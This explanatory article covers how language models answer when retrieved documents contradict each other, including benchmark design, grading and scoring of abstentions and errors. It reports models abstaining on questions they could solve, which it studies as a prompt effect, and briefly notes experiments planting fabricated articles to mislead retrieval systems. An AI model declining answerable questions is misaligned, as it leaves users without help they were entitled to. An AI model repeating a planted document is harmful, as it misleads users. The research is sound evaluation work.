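# "I don't know" or a wrong answer: how language models respond to contradictory documents

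## What a model can do when its documents disagree

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from a very large body of text. Many chatbots now search for documents before they answer, so their replies draw on those documents as well as on what the model learned in training. When the documents contradict each other, the model can give the right claim, give the wrong one, answer that it does not know, or report both. Models differ in which of these they tend to do, and this matters because people often read the reply without opening the documents.

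### How documents reach a model

A language model stores factual knowledge in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and this knowledge is hard to correct or extend. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) connected a model to an outside collection of text and called the method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a name still in use. A retriever turns the question into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for the stored passages, and returns the closest matches. A language model, called the generator, then writes an answer from the question and those passages. The collection was Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words each.

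That system processed each passage separately with the question and then combined the results, giving more weight to the passages that matched the question best. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard pipeline, which places all the retrieved documents in the model's prompt together, so a single prompt can contain contradictory passages. Neither method determines which passage is true. A false passage can match the question as closely as a true one.

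Handling contradictions became more important when retrieval moved from Wikipedia to the open web. ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Bing and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) all draw on web pages, and "deep research" products collect many pages for one report. These systems have to handle whatever pages a search returns. Older RAG systems typically drew on small, vetted databases, as Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) point out in *The SMeL Test*, a benchmark of whether models can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

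### Why documents disagree

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), distinguishes conflict among supplied documents from conflict between a document and what the model learned in training, and both of these from inconsistency within what it learned. This section covers conflict among documents, but the model's memory can affect this too. Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which models favoured the passage that agreed with what they had already learned. Researchers who want to rule this out ask about things that do not exist.

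Some documents contradict each other because one of them contains a mistake. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for the release date of the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*. One page lists the season as running from April 4 to May 30, 2017, while another gives May 30 as the release date. Somebody probably confused the last episode with the first.

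Pages that were all correct when they were written can contradict each other because some are older than others. Cattan and colleagues searched for the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage and found pages that gave 35, 37 and 38.

Satire causes trouble when only the tone marks a statement as a joke. Soon after its full release in 2024, AI Overviews advised users to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. Ahdritz and Kleiman trace the advice to joke posts on Reddit and articles in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper.

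Documents can also disagree because someone has deliberately planted false ones. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added fabricated articles to genuine Wikipedia text. The attack worked on existing language models whether people or other models had written the fakes.

Some contradictions are only apparent, because the documents are about different things with the same name. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one document gives Michael Jordan's birth year as 1963 and another gives 1956. Both are correct, since the first is about the basketball player and the second is about a professor. A third document gives 1998, which is false. A good reply has to include both correct years, match each to the right man, and leave out 1998.

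Documents can differ without conflicting. "April 1912" and "Wednesday 10th April 1912" are compatible dates for the sailing of the Titanic. The grading instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) exclude differences of detail and phrasing for the same reason. They count only three things as conflicts: contradictions on a core fact, large differences in key numbers or dates, and clearly opposed conclusions.

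The cause matters because it determines what a good reply looks like. Cattan and colleagues propose that a model should prefer the recent figure when a source is out of date, disregard the inaccurate source when one is wrong, and combine the answers when several are correct. On a contested topic, such as whether fasting helps people with diabetes, it should set out the opposing views neutrally. They collected 458 search queries and had expert annotators label each one:

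| What the annotators found | Queries |
|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 |
| Different answers that can all be correct | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 |
| Outdated information | 62 |
| Misinformation | 5 |

These counts don't show how often each kind of disagreement occurs naturally, because Cattan and colleagues drew the queries from datasets already known for producing disagreement. Even so, only five cases involved misinformation. Cattan and colleagues suggest that search engines demote misleading pages before they reach the top ten results, which would explain why most earlier work on misinformation altered texts to create it. Experiments with planted falsehoods therefore show how a model handles a bad document, but not how often it receives one.

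Identifying why documents conflict is hard even for recent models. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 406 of the same queries with their search results. It named the right category for 70.0% of them, compared with 61.3% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to the paper, supplying the correct category in earlier work by Cattan and colleagues raised the share of suitable replies by about 24 percentage points.

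Difficulty also depends on the cause of the conflict, and the effect varies between models. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested models from 2025 on questions with one correct answer. When the conflict turned on dates, GPT-5 was right 68.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 61.9%. When one document contained plausible misinformation, GPT-5 scored 61.5% and Claude 54.6%, while Gemini fell to 38.6%. Accuracy scores don't show how Gemini handled the questions it missed, because a model loses the point whether it repeats the false document or declines to answer.

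### One agency, two budgets

Ahdritz and Kleiman invented a federal agency, the National Institute for Disability Prevention and Rehabilitation Services, and had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, write about it in different styles. One document imitates an *Encyclopedia Britannica* article in which the agency has an annual budget of $11 billion. The other imitates a story on fanfiction.net whose main character, Clara, remembers reading somewhere that the agency had $9.5 billion a year. Each document includes the web address of its supposed source.

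Suppose a user asks for the agency's annual budget. Because the agency is fictional, a model can't have learned the answer in training and has only the two documents as evidence. The encyclopedia's figure counts as correct because an encyclopedia is the better source, since editors check its figures, whereas a character in a short story can believe any number.

If the model replies "$11 billion", the user gets the answer they wanted and loses nothing important, although they never learn that there was another figure. The rubric for search agents mentioned above is stricter, since it covers whether the answer reflects the conflict as well as whether a conflict exists. An answer of only "$11 billion" might not meet it.

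If the model replies "$9.5 billion", the user is worse off than before they asked. This reply is a confident error, a wrong answer stated without a hedge. The term refers only to the wording, whatever probability the model assigned to the figure. A user who cannot see the documents has no reason to check the reply, because the correct answer would have the same form and tone.

"I don't know" is an abstention, a reply that declines to give an answer. It fails the user here, because the answer was in the documents and a careful reader would have found it in seconds. But the user knows that they still lack a figure and can look elsewhere. They cannot tell whether the search found nothing or found two figures that disagreed, and those situations call for different next steps.

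Finally, the model can report both answers. "Either $11 billion or $9.5 billion" contains the right answer, but it leaves the user to choose with less information than the model had. The user might reasonably read the two numbers as the ends of an official estimate. Naming the sources makes the reply far more useful, because almost anyone who reads "$11 billion according to an encyclopedia, $9.5 billion according to a fan-fiction story" can immediately tell which figure to trust.

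Whether a wrong answer or an abstention is the worse failure depends on what the user does next. A wrong figure does little harm to someone who is idly curious, but someone about to print it would much rather the model had abstained.

The ranking of the replies also depends on the documents. The agency case is a resolvable conflict because the supplied evidence, here the quality of the sources, favours one answer. If both documents were instead anonymous forum posts of the same date, the conflict would be unresolvable, because nothing supplied would favour either figure. "$11 billion" would then be a guess, even if it happened to be right, and it would be better to abstain or give both figures. Much of the research deals with resolvable conflicts. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) notes that many benchmarks assume a conflict has one recoverable answer, and its own evaluation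 uses conflicts that are unresolvable by design. A model that abstains often will tend to score poorly on tests with a recoverable answer and may score well on tests without one, even if it behaves the same way on both.

### Hallucination, reasoning and model families

Studies in this area often report a "hallucination rate", a term that can mislead because *hallucination* usually suggests that a model has made something up. A common definition, given in *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), is output that departs from real-world facts or from the input. The reply "$9.5 billion" doesn't fit this definition well, because there are no real-world facts about an invented agency and the figure appears word for word in the input. The model's mistake was to repeat a bad document. Ahdritz and Kleiman therefore treat such errors as a separate category of hallucination, caused by poor filtering of the supplied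 text.

A hallucination rate can't be interpreted without its definition, which varies between studies and even within one. Ahdritz and Kleiman use three definitions for their three tasks. When the model has a single unreliable document, any reply other than an abstention counts as a hallucination. When it has a reliable and an unreliable document that disagree, any reply other than the correct answer counts as one, including "I don't know", which is a success in the first task. When it has to write a summary, a hallucination occurs if a second model finds that the unreliable document influenced the text.

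A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, has been trained to write out a long chain of intermediate text before it answers. A conventional model, such as GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, has been trained to follow requests (instruction tuning) and answers without such a chain. In some models, reasoning is a setting. Ahdritz and Kleiman ran Claude 3.7 with reasoning off, so it counts as a conventional model in their results. Khatri and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on and off, but in Gemini 3.8 Flash they could only reduce reasoning, not turn it off.

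A model family is a group of models from one developer with related training, such as Gemini, Llama or Claude. One family can appear more cautious than another because of which models were tested. Every Llama model that Ahdritz and Kleiman tested was conventional, and the one Gemini model was a reasoning model, so a gap between the two could come from the family, the reasoning, or both.

On the task with two contradictory documents, Ahdritz and Kleiman found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a marked tendency to answer "I don't know", while o3 rarely did. Both models date from 2025, and it is unclear whether their relatives and successors behave the same way. Whether abstaining reduces errors is also an open question, because it does so only when the model declines questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Declining questions it would have got right loses correct answers without preventing any errors.

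The last question is why reasoning models, as a group, beat conventional models at choosing between the two documents. A longer chain of reasoning doesn't always help with conflicting sources. When Khatri and colleagues tested the related task of naming the cause of a conflict, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0% at its lowest reasoning level and 66.7% at its higher, default level.

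## Building the test: the right response, the prompt and the grading

How often a model abstains or gives a wrong answer depends partly on choices researchers make before they run it. They decide which reply counts as right, which documents accompany each question, what the prompt allows and how to grade the replies. Any of these choices can change a model's score by more than the gap between two rival models.

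### Which reply counts as right

A model given contradictory documents could answer from the better source, abstain, or report the disagreement. Each policy has defenders and suits some questions better than others.

Answering from the better source makes most sense when the evidence settles the matter, as it does for the invented agency's budget. Mentioning the other figure only adds a doubt that the evidence doesn't justify. Cattan and colleagues apply this standard when one document is false. One sample reply to their question about *Prison Break* gives April 4, 2017 as the premiere, then adds that the season "was released on May 30, 2017". They mark it unsuitable, although it contains the right date, because it tries to reconcile two pages when one is wrong. They are more lenient with old information. A good reply can say that 279 people had visited the International Space Station by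 March 2024 and mention lower figures, as long as it labels them as older.

This standard is harder to meet than including the right answer somewhere in the reply. When Cattan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, its replies included the right answer for 90.8% of the 228 questions that had a single correct answer. Combining their category results shows that about 77% of its replies to these questions also handled the documents suitably. In the failures they read, the model often expressed uncertainty or listed several answers where one was enough.

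The case for abstaining is strongest when nothing favours either answer, as when two anonymous forum posts give different figures. Reporting both figures may not help someone who needs one number, and both could be wrong. Abstaining is also right when no document contains the answer.

Some benchmarks never reward abstention. Cattan and colleagues use five categories, and abstaining is not the right response in any of them. They also removed the 18 queries whose search results were all irrelevant.

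*Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) argues for reporting the disagreement. People who use a search engine compare the pages themselves, whereas a chatbot compares them for the user and shows only the result. The user therefore won't learn about a serious opposing view if the chatbot leaves it out.

Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, ConfRAG, contains 1,814 real questions with an average of 9.58 web documents each. For 57.2% of the questions, the documents include mutually exclusive claims. That figure doesn't represent ordinary searches, because the researchers selected questions likely to divide people.

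ConfRAG's answer key lists more than one answer to each question, along with the documents that support each answer and the reasons they give. One question is whether to avoid dairy when you have a cold. One page recommends avoiding it because a milk protein can increase mucus, while two others say there is no need. The model has to return both answers, identify which pages support each one and give the pages' reasons.

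A model that reports every answer presents an error as a legitimate view when one of the answers is false. Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs, the source of the Michael Jordan example, to test whether a model includes every valid answer and leaves out the false ones. Its 500 questions have an average of 2.20 valid answers and 5.53 documents each. Between one and three documents support each valid answer. Each question also has up to two documents containing misinformation, which the researchers created by replacing the correct answer in a retrieved page with a plausible wrong one, and up to two that are irrelevant or of low quality. The best score with existing retrieval methods was 32.6%, from Llama 3.3 70B.

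RAMDocs also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a conflict can be resolved. An altered page keeps its original style and most of its content, and a valid answer may have only one page supporting it. A model might then need outside knowledge to identify the false page, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean it read the documents badly.

The best policy therefore depends on the question:

- **Resolvable conflicts:** the model should answer from the better source. Ahdritz and Kleiman enforce this strictly in the SMeL Test, where a reply that gives two answers counts as wrong.
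- **Unresolvable conflicts:** a fair grader would accept either an abstention or a reply that attributes each figure to its source, and would reject a single figure.
- **Several true answers:** the reply should include them all and explain how they fit together. Asked who has the biggest airport, a model should name King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia for land area and Atlanta for passenger traffic. Abstaining would be a plain failure.
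- **Contested questions:** the model should report the main views without picking a winner.

A benchmark that mixes these cases needs a label on each question, because one rule for all of them would penalise good replies.

### Controls

A model can fail on contradictory documents for reasons unrelated to the contradiction. It might rely on memory, favour whichever document comes first, or lose track of a long prompt. Researchers can separate these causes by running several versions of the same question, as in this design for the agency's budget:

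| Documents supplied | Right reply | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article | $11 billion | The model has trouble even without a conflict |
| Encyclopedia article and an unrelated page | $11 billion | Extra text is enough to cause trouble |
| Unrelated page | Abstention | The model guesses when it has no evidence |
| Encyclopedia article, then the story | $11 billion | The conflict causes trouble, if the model passed the versions above |
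| Story, then the encyclopedia article | $11 billion | If the model passed the previous version, the order matters |

If the subject of a question is invented, the model can't answer from memory, provided that the subject really is new. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, which produced phrases such as "entermolecule chemistry". They then discarded any phrase that appeared in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. This check can miss existing phrases because the collection ends in 2023 and doesn't cover everything.

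A model may abstain on an invented subject because the name is unfamiliar, whatever the documents contain. The version with only the encyclopedia article would reveal this. Results on invented subjects may also fail to carry over to real ones. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates on invented concepts with rates on real ones. The correlation was 0.755 for rare real concepts and 0.322 for common ones, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They supplied no documents, so their results only indirectly support using invented subjects in tests with contradictory documents.

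Swapping the order of the documents controls for a model's preference for one position in the prompt. A model that always repeats the first document scores 100% if the encyclopedia always comes first and 0% if it always comes second. Running every pair in both orders brings its score to 50%, the same as guessing, and the habit is visible in the individual replies. Under stricter grading, the model gets credit for a pair only if it is right in both orders.

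Researchers can add irrelevant text to separate the effect of a contradiction from the effect of extra text. If accuracy falls by 10 points when they add the contradictory fan-fiction story, and by 10 points when they add an unrelated page of the same length, the contradiction probably isn't the cause. Real searches also return irrelevant pages. When Cattan and colleagues searched for where peaches come from, they found some pages that named China and another that praised the peaches at a farm in Placerville, California.

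The test also needs to control the number of documents on each side, because a model may follow the majority. In an example from *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), a model was asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. The answer key says that only importing and selling gum are illegal. The model answered correctly at first, but when prompted to reconsider the conflicting evidence, it changed its answer, citing four documents that said chewing was also illegal. A test with one document on each side can't detect this tendency, and a test with five against one can't easily separate it from a judgement about quality.

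The most informative comparison is between a model's responses to the same question with good evidence, with no evidence and with conflicting evidence. GRAB-RAG, a benchmark for retrieval systems, also pairs contexts for the same question. Without such a comparison, a model that abstains on everything would seem careful. In Jung and Gonen's tests, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave the fewest answers about things that don't exist, but they also tended to abstain more than other models on things that do.

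### What the prompt permits

A model abstains more often when the prompt offers abstention as an option. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, measured this effect with 1,000 logic questions, each made up of premises and a conclusion that was definitely true or false. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, first with only "True" and "False" as options and then with "Unknown" as well. Adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time.

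That alone doesn't show that the abstentions were unnecessary, since the models might have been guessing before. Ling and colleagues therefore reran the questions on which a model had abstained, without the "Unknown" option. Accuracy averaged about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The difference from 50% gives an estimate of how many answers the abstentions had hidden. Let *k* be the share of these questions that the model can solve, and suppose it guesses on the rest and gets half of them right. Then:

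accuracy on the rerun = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 66% gives a *k* of about 32%. On this estimate, the models could have solved roughly a third of the questions they declined, and their refusals on the other two thirds are consistent with real uncertainty.

Around this average, accuracy in the rerun ranged from 52.5% to 83.4% depending on the model and the dataset. The lowest figure was for GPT-5.4-nano on the harder dataset, where it had abstained on 69.4% of the questions. Ling and colleagues call this the clearest single case against genuine uncertainty, but the model did hardly better than guessing in their own rerun, so most of its abstentions look justified. Its accuracy before they added "Unknown" was 61.9%, about what it would score if it could solve 24% of the questions and guessed on the rest.

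Other results support their claim that the option itself has an effect. When they replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean", the models chose that word almost as often. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Moving "Unknown" to a different place in the list changed the abstention rate by at most 4.1 points. But the models' choice also depended on the question. When "Unknown" was the correct answer, they selected it 85.1% of the time.

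The effect was smaller on questions with four possible answers, where adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. None of the questions involved conflicting documents, so these percentages can't be applied to tests that do, but the rerun method can. A researcher could take the budget questions on which a model abstained, remove the permission to abstain, and ask it to choose between the two figures. Guessing would again give 50%. A much higher score would mean that the model could often identify the better source but had abstained anyway.

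The wording of the question matters even when the prompt doesn't mention abstention. Jung and Gonen asked GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, about their invented terms in several ways, using its low reasoning setting. When they asked whether a term existed, 4.1% of replies treated it as real. That rose to 54.8% when they asked what the term meant and 72.7% when they asked about a place connected with it. A question about an agency's budget presupposes that the agency has one, so it resembles the two harder questions.

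Two studies' abstention rates aren't comparable unless their prompts match. Suppose one study reports that a model abstains 5% of the time and another reports 35% for a different model. If only the second prompt included the sentence "Say 'I don't know' if you are unsure", the gap could come entirely from that sentence. The prompts also need to match in whether they ask for a single answer, warn that some sources may be unreliable, and restrict the reply to a fixed list of answers.

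Comparing models within one study avoids most of this problem, but a prompt can affect some models more than others. On the harder logic dataset, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 78.4% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 76.5% without "Unknown" in the prompt. With it, Gemini scored 54.1% and DeepSeek 53.0%. Both gaps could be due to chance, but they show that a ranking can depend on a single word in the prompt. A careful study would run at least two prompts and report whether the ranking holds.

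### Classifying the replies

Many replies don't fall neatly into "correct", "wrong" and "abstention". These are possible replies to the question about the agency's budget, with a class for each:

| Reply | Class |
|---|---|
| "Probably $11 billion." | Correct, with a hedge |
| "$9.5 billion, but I'm not certain." | Wrong, with a hedge, so not a confident error |
| "$11 billion, although a fan-fiction story gives $9.5 billion." | Correct, and reports the disagreement |
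| "Either $11 billion or $9.5 billion." | Both values, with no choice between them |
| "The sources disagree, so I can't give a figure." | Abstention that reports the disagreement |
| "I don't know the budget, but the agency runs 40 hospitals." | Abstention with an unsupported claim |

Hedged replies should count as answers when they commit to a value, because a user will probably act on "probably $11 billion". Replies that give both values need their own class. If a grader checks only for "$11 billion", the fourth reply passes, and a model could score perfectly by listing every figure in the documents. If a study publishes the count for each class, readers who prefer a different grading policy can calculate their own scores.

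Jung and Gonen found the problem in the last row of the table when they read 64 replies that they had counted as abstentions. Of these, 11 (17.2%) also contained false information. Typically, the model declined to describe the invented concept and then made claims about related ones. With only 64 replies, the true share could plausibly be from about 10% to 28%. Their hallucination rate is the share of replies that are not abstentions, so it doesn't count these false statements.

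Their definition of abstention is also broad. It covers admitting ignorance, suggesting that the user made a typo, asking for more context, and guessing a word's meaning from its parts. It even includes declining to give one detail while treating the invented thing as real. Counting only admissions of ignorance would give fewer abstentions for the same replies.

At medium and high reasoning levels, GPT-OSS 20B often reached its length limit before answering, and Jung and Gonen calculated its rates from the completed replies only. This is reasonable if the study also reports how many replies are missing. The questions on which a model reaches its limit may well be the hardest ones, so leaving them out could improve its score.

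### Mistakes by the grader

The grading method that takes the least computation is to search each reply for keywords. Yuan and colleagues do this in ConfRAG, counting an answer as present if the reply contains any of its keywords. This gives the same result every time but, as they acknowledge, misses some correct answers that are worded differently. It can also produce false matches. For example, one answer to the dairy question has the keyword "No", which the software will find inside "I don't know" unless it checks for whole words.

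Their results show why a human score is a useful reference. On a scale from 0 to 1, people scored only 0.510 for including the right answers, so the 0.452 scored by GPT-4.1-mini, the best model on this measure, is better than it looks on its own.

Most recent studies instead use a judge model, a language model instructed to classify replies. Judge models handle paraphrase but make other mistakes. Cattan and colleagues compared theirs with human judgements on 100 replies and found it 89% accurate, though with so small a sample the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between about 81% and 94%. The judge for AbstentionBench, a benchmark of questions that a model should decline, was 88% accurate on a hand-labelled sample.

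A judge's mistakes don't simply cancel out. The abstention rate that a study reports has two parts, the real abstentions that the judge detects and the ordinary answers that it mislabels as abstentions:

reported rate = (true rate × share of abstentions detected) + ((1 − true rate) × share of answers mislabelled)

Suppose a judge detects 90% of abstentions and mislabels 10% of answers as abstentions. A model that abstains half the time gets a reported rate of 50%, which is correct. A model that abstains 5% of the time gets 14%, nearly three times its true rate. The real gap between the two models is 45 points, but the study would report 36. Mislabeled answers matter most for models that rarely abstain, since almost all of their replies are answers.

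When the judge mistakes a wrong answer for an abstention, the measured error rate also falls, which makes the model look more cautious and more accurate than it is.

If researchers know both of the judge's error rates, they can solve the equation for the true rate. Here they would subtract 10 points from the reported rate and divide by 0.8, which turns 14% back into 5%. A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because it doesn't distinguish missed abstentions from mislabelled answers.

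The judge's error rate may also differ between the models under test. It could easily misread a model that hedges its answers but read a terse one correctly, and a difference in style would then appear in the results as a difference in abstention. Jung and Gonen checked their judge on 120 replies and found that it agreed with their human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another. This is good evidence for the judge overall, but comparing model families requires a separate check for each family. Separate checks would be especially useful here because the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the models tested.

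Liu and colleagues examined 50 cases in which their judge disagreed with the answer key, and in 28 of them the key was wrong or out of date. The judge was therefore more accurate than its measured accuracy suggested. But because they looked only at disagreements, they could not find cases where the judge and the key made the same mistake.

Human annotators don't always agree on the answer key either. Those who checked ConfRAG agreed on 89.2% of their judgements, but their kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.642. Those two figures imply they would have agreed about 70% of the time by chance.

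### Grading longer answers

A report of several paragraphs can handle one conflict well and overlook another, so a single label for the whole text conceals a lot. ConflictScore, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, grades it in three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate factual claims.
2. It compares each claim with each document and records whether the document supports it, contradicts it or is irrelevant.
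3. A simple calculation turns these labels into two scores, both of which are better when they are lower.

The first score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. For the second score, Liu and colleagues find the proportion of documents relevant to each claim that contradict it, then average this over all the claims. In their worked example, the documents conflict over four of an answer's six claims, so the first score is 0.67. The second score is 0.38.

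Older methods treat the documents as one body of evidence and accept a claim if any document supports it, so they would give that answer full marks. ConflictScore instead rewards answers that acknowledge both sides. It counts a document as supporting a claim even if the document supports only part of the claim, so every document can count as supporting a sentence that covers both views.

The two documents about the agency show a limitation of the method. If the reply is "$11 billion", the encyclopedia supports it and the story contradicts it, so the first score is 1 and the second is 0.5. A reply of "$9.5 billion" gets the same scores. A reply of "Either $11 billion or $9.5 billion" would get a perfect 0 on both, since each document supports part of it.

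ConflictScore treats all documents as equally reliable, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore suits contested questions, where a good answer presents both sides, but can't replace an answer key when one source is clearly better. Evaluators also need to read the two scores together, because a made-up figure of $7 billion, which both documents contradict and neither supports, would get a perfect 0 on the first score and the worst possible 1 on the second.

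ConflictScore relies on a judge model, whose accuracy varies with the material. Liu and colleagues tested it on 2,293 claims with known labels. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 90.1% of the conflicts and correctly found no conflict in 97.7% of the cases without one. Claude Haiku 4.5 did nearly as well overall, but on claims about contested opinions it found a conflict in 29% of the cases that had none. Documents that contradicted themselves were a common difficulty, such as an article that first suggests cats can read human emotions and later says there is no scientific evidence for it.

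How the judge divides an answer into claims also matters. Liu and colleagues had three models write reports on 100 contested topics, using prompts with no advice about conflict, brief advice to hedge, or detailed rules for attributing each view. The advice made little difference. For GPT-5.4-mini, the share of claims in conflict was 51.3% with no advice, 50.4% with brief advice and 50.2% with detailed rules. For Qwen3-32B, the shares were 53.9%, 52.0% and 55.8%.

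The models may have ignored the advice, but Liu and colleagues suggest another explanation. A model that follows the detailed rules may write "A reports X; B reports Y", and the judge may split this into two claims that each take one side. The judge then counts both as conflicts, although the report as a whole is balanced.

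## Scoring: how abstention and error rates are related

Once a grader has sorted the replies, a study still has to turn the counts into a score, and the choice of formula can reverse the ranking of two models. The simplest version keeps three classes. Let *c* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly, *w* the share it answers wrongly and *a* the share on which it abstains, so that

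*c* + *w* + *a* = 1

Hedged answers still count as answers, and a reply that gives both figures has to go into one of the three classes.

Suppose model X gets 70% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and abstains on 25%. Model Y gets 80% right and 18% wrong, and abstains on 2%.

| Measure | Formula | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | *w* | 5% | 18% |
| Non-correct rate | *w* + *a* | 30% | 20% |
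| Coverage | *c* + *w* | 75% | 98% |
| Error among answered | *w*/(*c* + *w*) | 6.7% | 18.4% |
| Wrong answers as a share of non-correct replies | *w*/(*w* + *a*) | 16.7% | 90% |

Y has the lower non-correct rate, 1 − *c*, which counts abstentions and wrong answers equally, but X does better on all three error measures that distinguish between them.

Researchers have used every measure in this table as a "hallucination rate". In the definitions given earlier, Ahdritz and Kleiman use the non-correct rate for two conflicting documents, and Jung and Gonen use coverage for invented subjects. The error rate and the error among answered appear in studies described below.

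The formula in the last row comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall launched in October 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. It divides the number of incorrect answers by the number of all responses that are not correct, including partial answers. The resulting rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, but not how often it fails. A model that answers 99 out of 100 questions correctly and gets the last one wrong has a rate of 100%.

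A model can also lower this rate without making fewer errors. Suppose that, out of every hundred questions, Y starts declining ten that it used to answer correctly. It is then correct on 70%, still wrong on 18%, and abstains on 12%. The rate falls from 90% to 60%, while error among answered rises from 18.4% to 20.5%.

The error rate among answered questions means little without coverage, the share of questions the model answers. A model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the rest has an error rate of 0%.

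### The price of a wrong answer

A single score can combine accuracy and errors if the evaluator sets a penalty *L* for each wrong answer:

score = *c* − *L* × *w*

With no penalty for wrong answers, the score is ordinary accuracy, and Y scores 80 points to X's 70. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, X scores 65 and Y scores 62. Artificial Analysis publishes a net score that also penalizes wrong answers, in which zero means equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

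The two models tie when 0.70 − 0.05*L* = 0.80 − 0.18*L*, or when *L* is about 0.77. Out of every hundred questions, Y answers 23 more than X, getting 10 more right and 13 more wrong. Y is therefore the better choice only if the credit for 10 right answers exceeds the penalty for 13 wrong ones.

The same reasoning tells a model when to answer a single question. Suppose its best answer has a probability *p* of being right. Answering earns 1 point with probability *p* and loses *L* points with probability 1 − *p*, while abstaining earns nothing. The model should answer when

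*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so the model should always answer.

Evaluators can get the same effect by rewarding abstention. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0, the model should answer when its probability of being correct, *p*, exceeds *t*. Giving 75% credit for "I don't know" therefore creates the same incentive as a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer.

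Under this rule, if two anonymous posts give different budgets for the invented agency and there is no reason to prefer either, the model should abstain whenever the penalty is above 1, because neither figure can be more than 50% likely to be right. When the encyclopedia and the fan-fiction story disagree, a model might give the encyclopedia's figure an 85% chance of being right. It should then answer at a penalty of 3 but abstain at a penalty of 9, even though the evidence favours the encyclopedia.

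The rule is much older than language models. It is a form of Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in a 1970 paper on recognition systems. Such a system assigns each input to a category, as when a machine reads a printed character, and it can reject an input instead of classifying it. Let *E* be the cost of an error, *R* the cost of a rejection and *C* the cost of a correct decision. Chow's rule accepts the most probable category if its probability exceeds

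(*E* − *R*)/(*E* − *C*)

and rejects the input otherwise. In the scoring scheme above, an error costs *L*, an abstention costs 0 and a correct answer costs −1 because it earns a point, so the threshold is again *L*/(1 + *L*).

Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are correct. A model that estimates a 90% chance of being right when the real chance is 60% will answer too often even if it follows the rule.

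### Risk-coverage curves

Researchers often treat abstention as an adjustable setting. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) uses a standard framework in which one part chooses an answer and another releases it only if a confidence score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions answered. If correct answers tend to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones, it also lowers the error rate among answered questions, which this literature calls selective risk. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

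Imagine a model facing 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 80% on another 30, 60% on another 20 and 20% on the last 10. If it answers the ones it is surest of first, these are its expected results:

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Error among answered | Score, no penalty | Score, *L* = 1 | Score, *L* = 3 | Score, *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 | 2 | 5.0% | 38 | 36 | 32 | **20** |
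| 70 | 62 | 8 | 11.4% | 62 | 54 | **38** | −10 |
| 90 | 74 | 16 | 17.8% | 74 | **58** | 26 | −70 |
| 100 | 76 | 24 | 24.0% | **76** | 52 | 4 | −140 |

The first and fourth columns give four points on the curve. The best score for each penalty, shown in bold, comes from following the answering rule. At a penalty of 3, for example, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%.

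If the confidence score contained no information about which answers are correct, the curve would be flat, with an error of 24% at every level of coverage. The error at full coverage measures the model's accuracy when it answers every question. How far the error drops as coverage decreases shows how well the confidence score separates correct answers from wrong ones.

Most published comparisons give only one point per model, as with X and Y. X may simply be using a stricter threshold. If Y withheld 23 more answers and 13 of them were wrong, its results would match X's exactly, with no change in its underlying answers. Researchers have to compare the models at the same coverage to find out which is better at a given level of caution.

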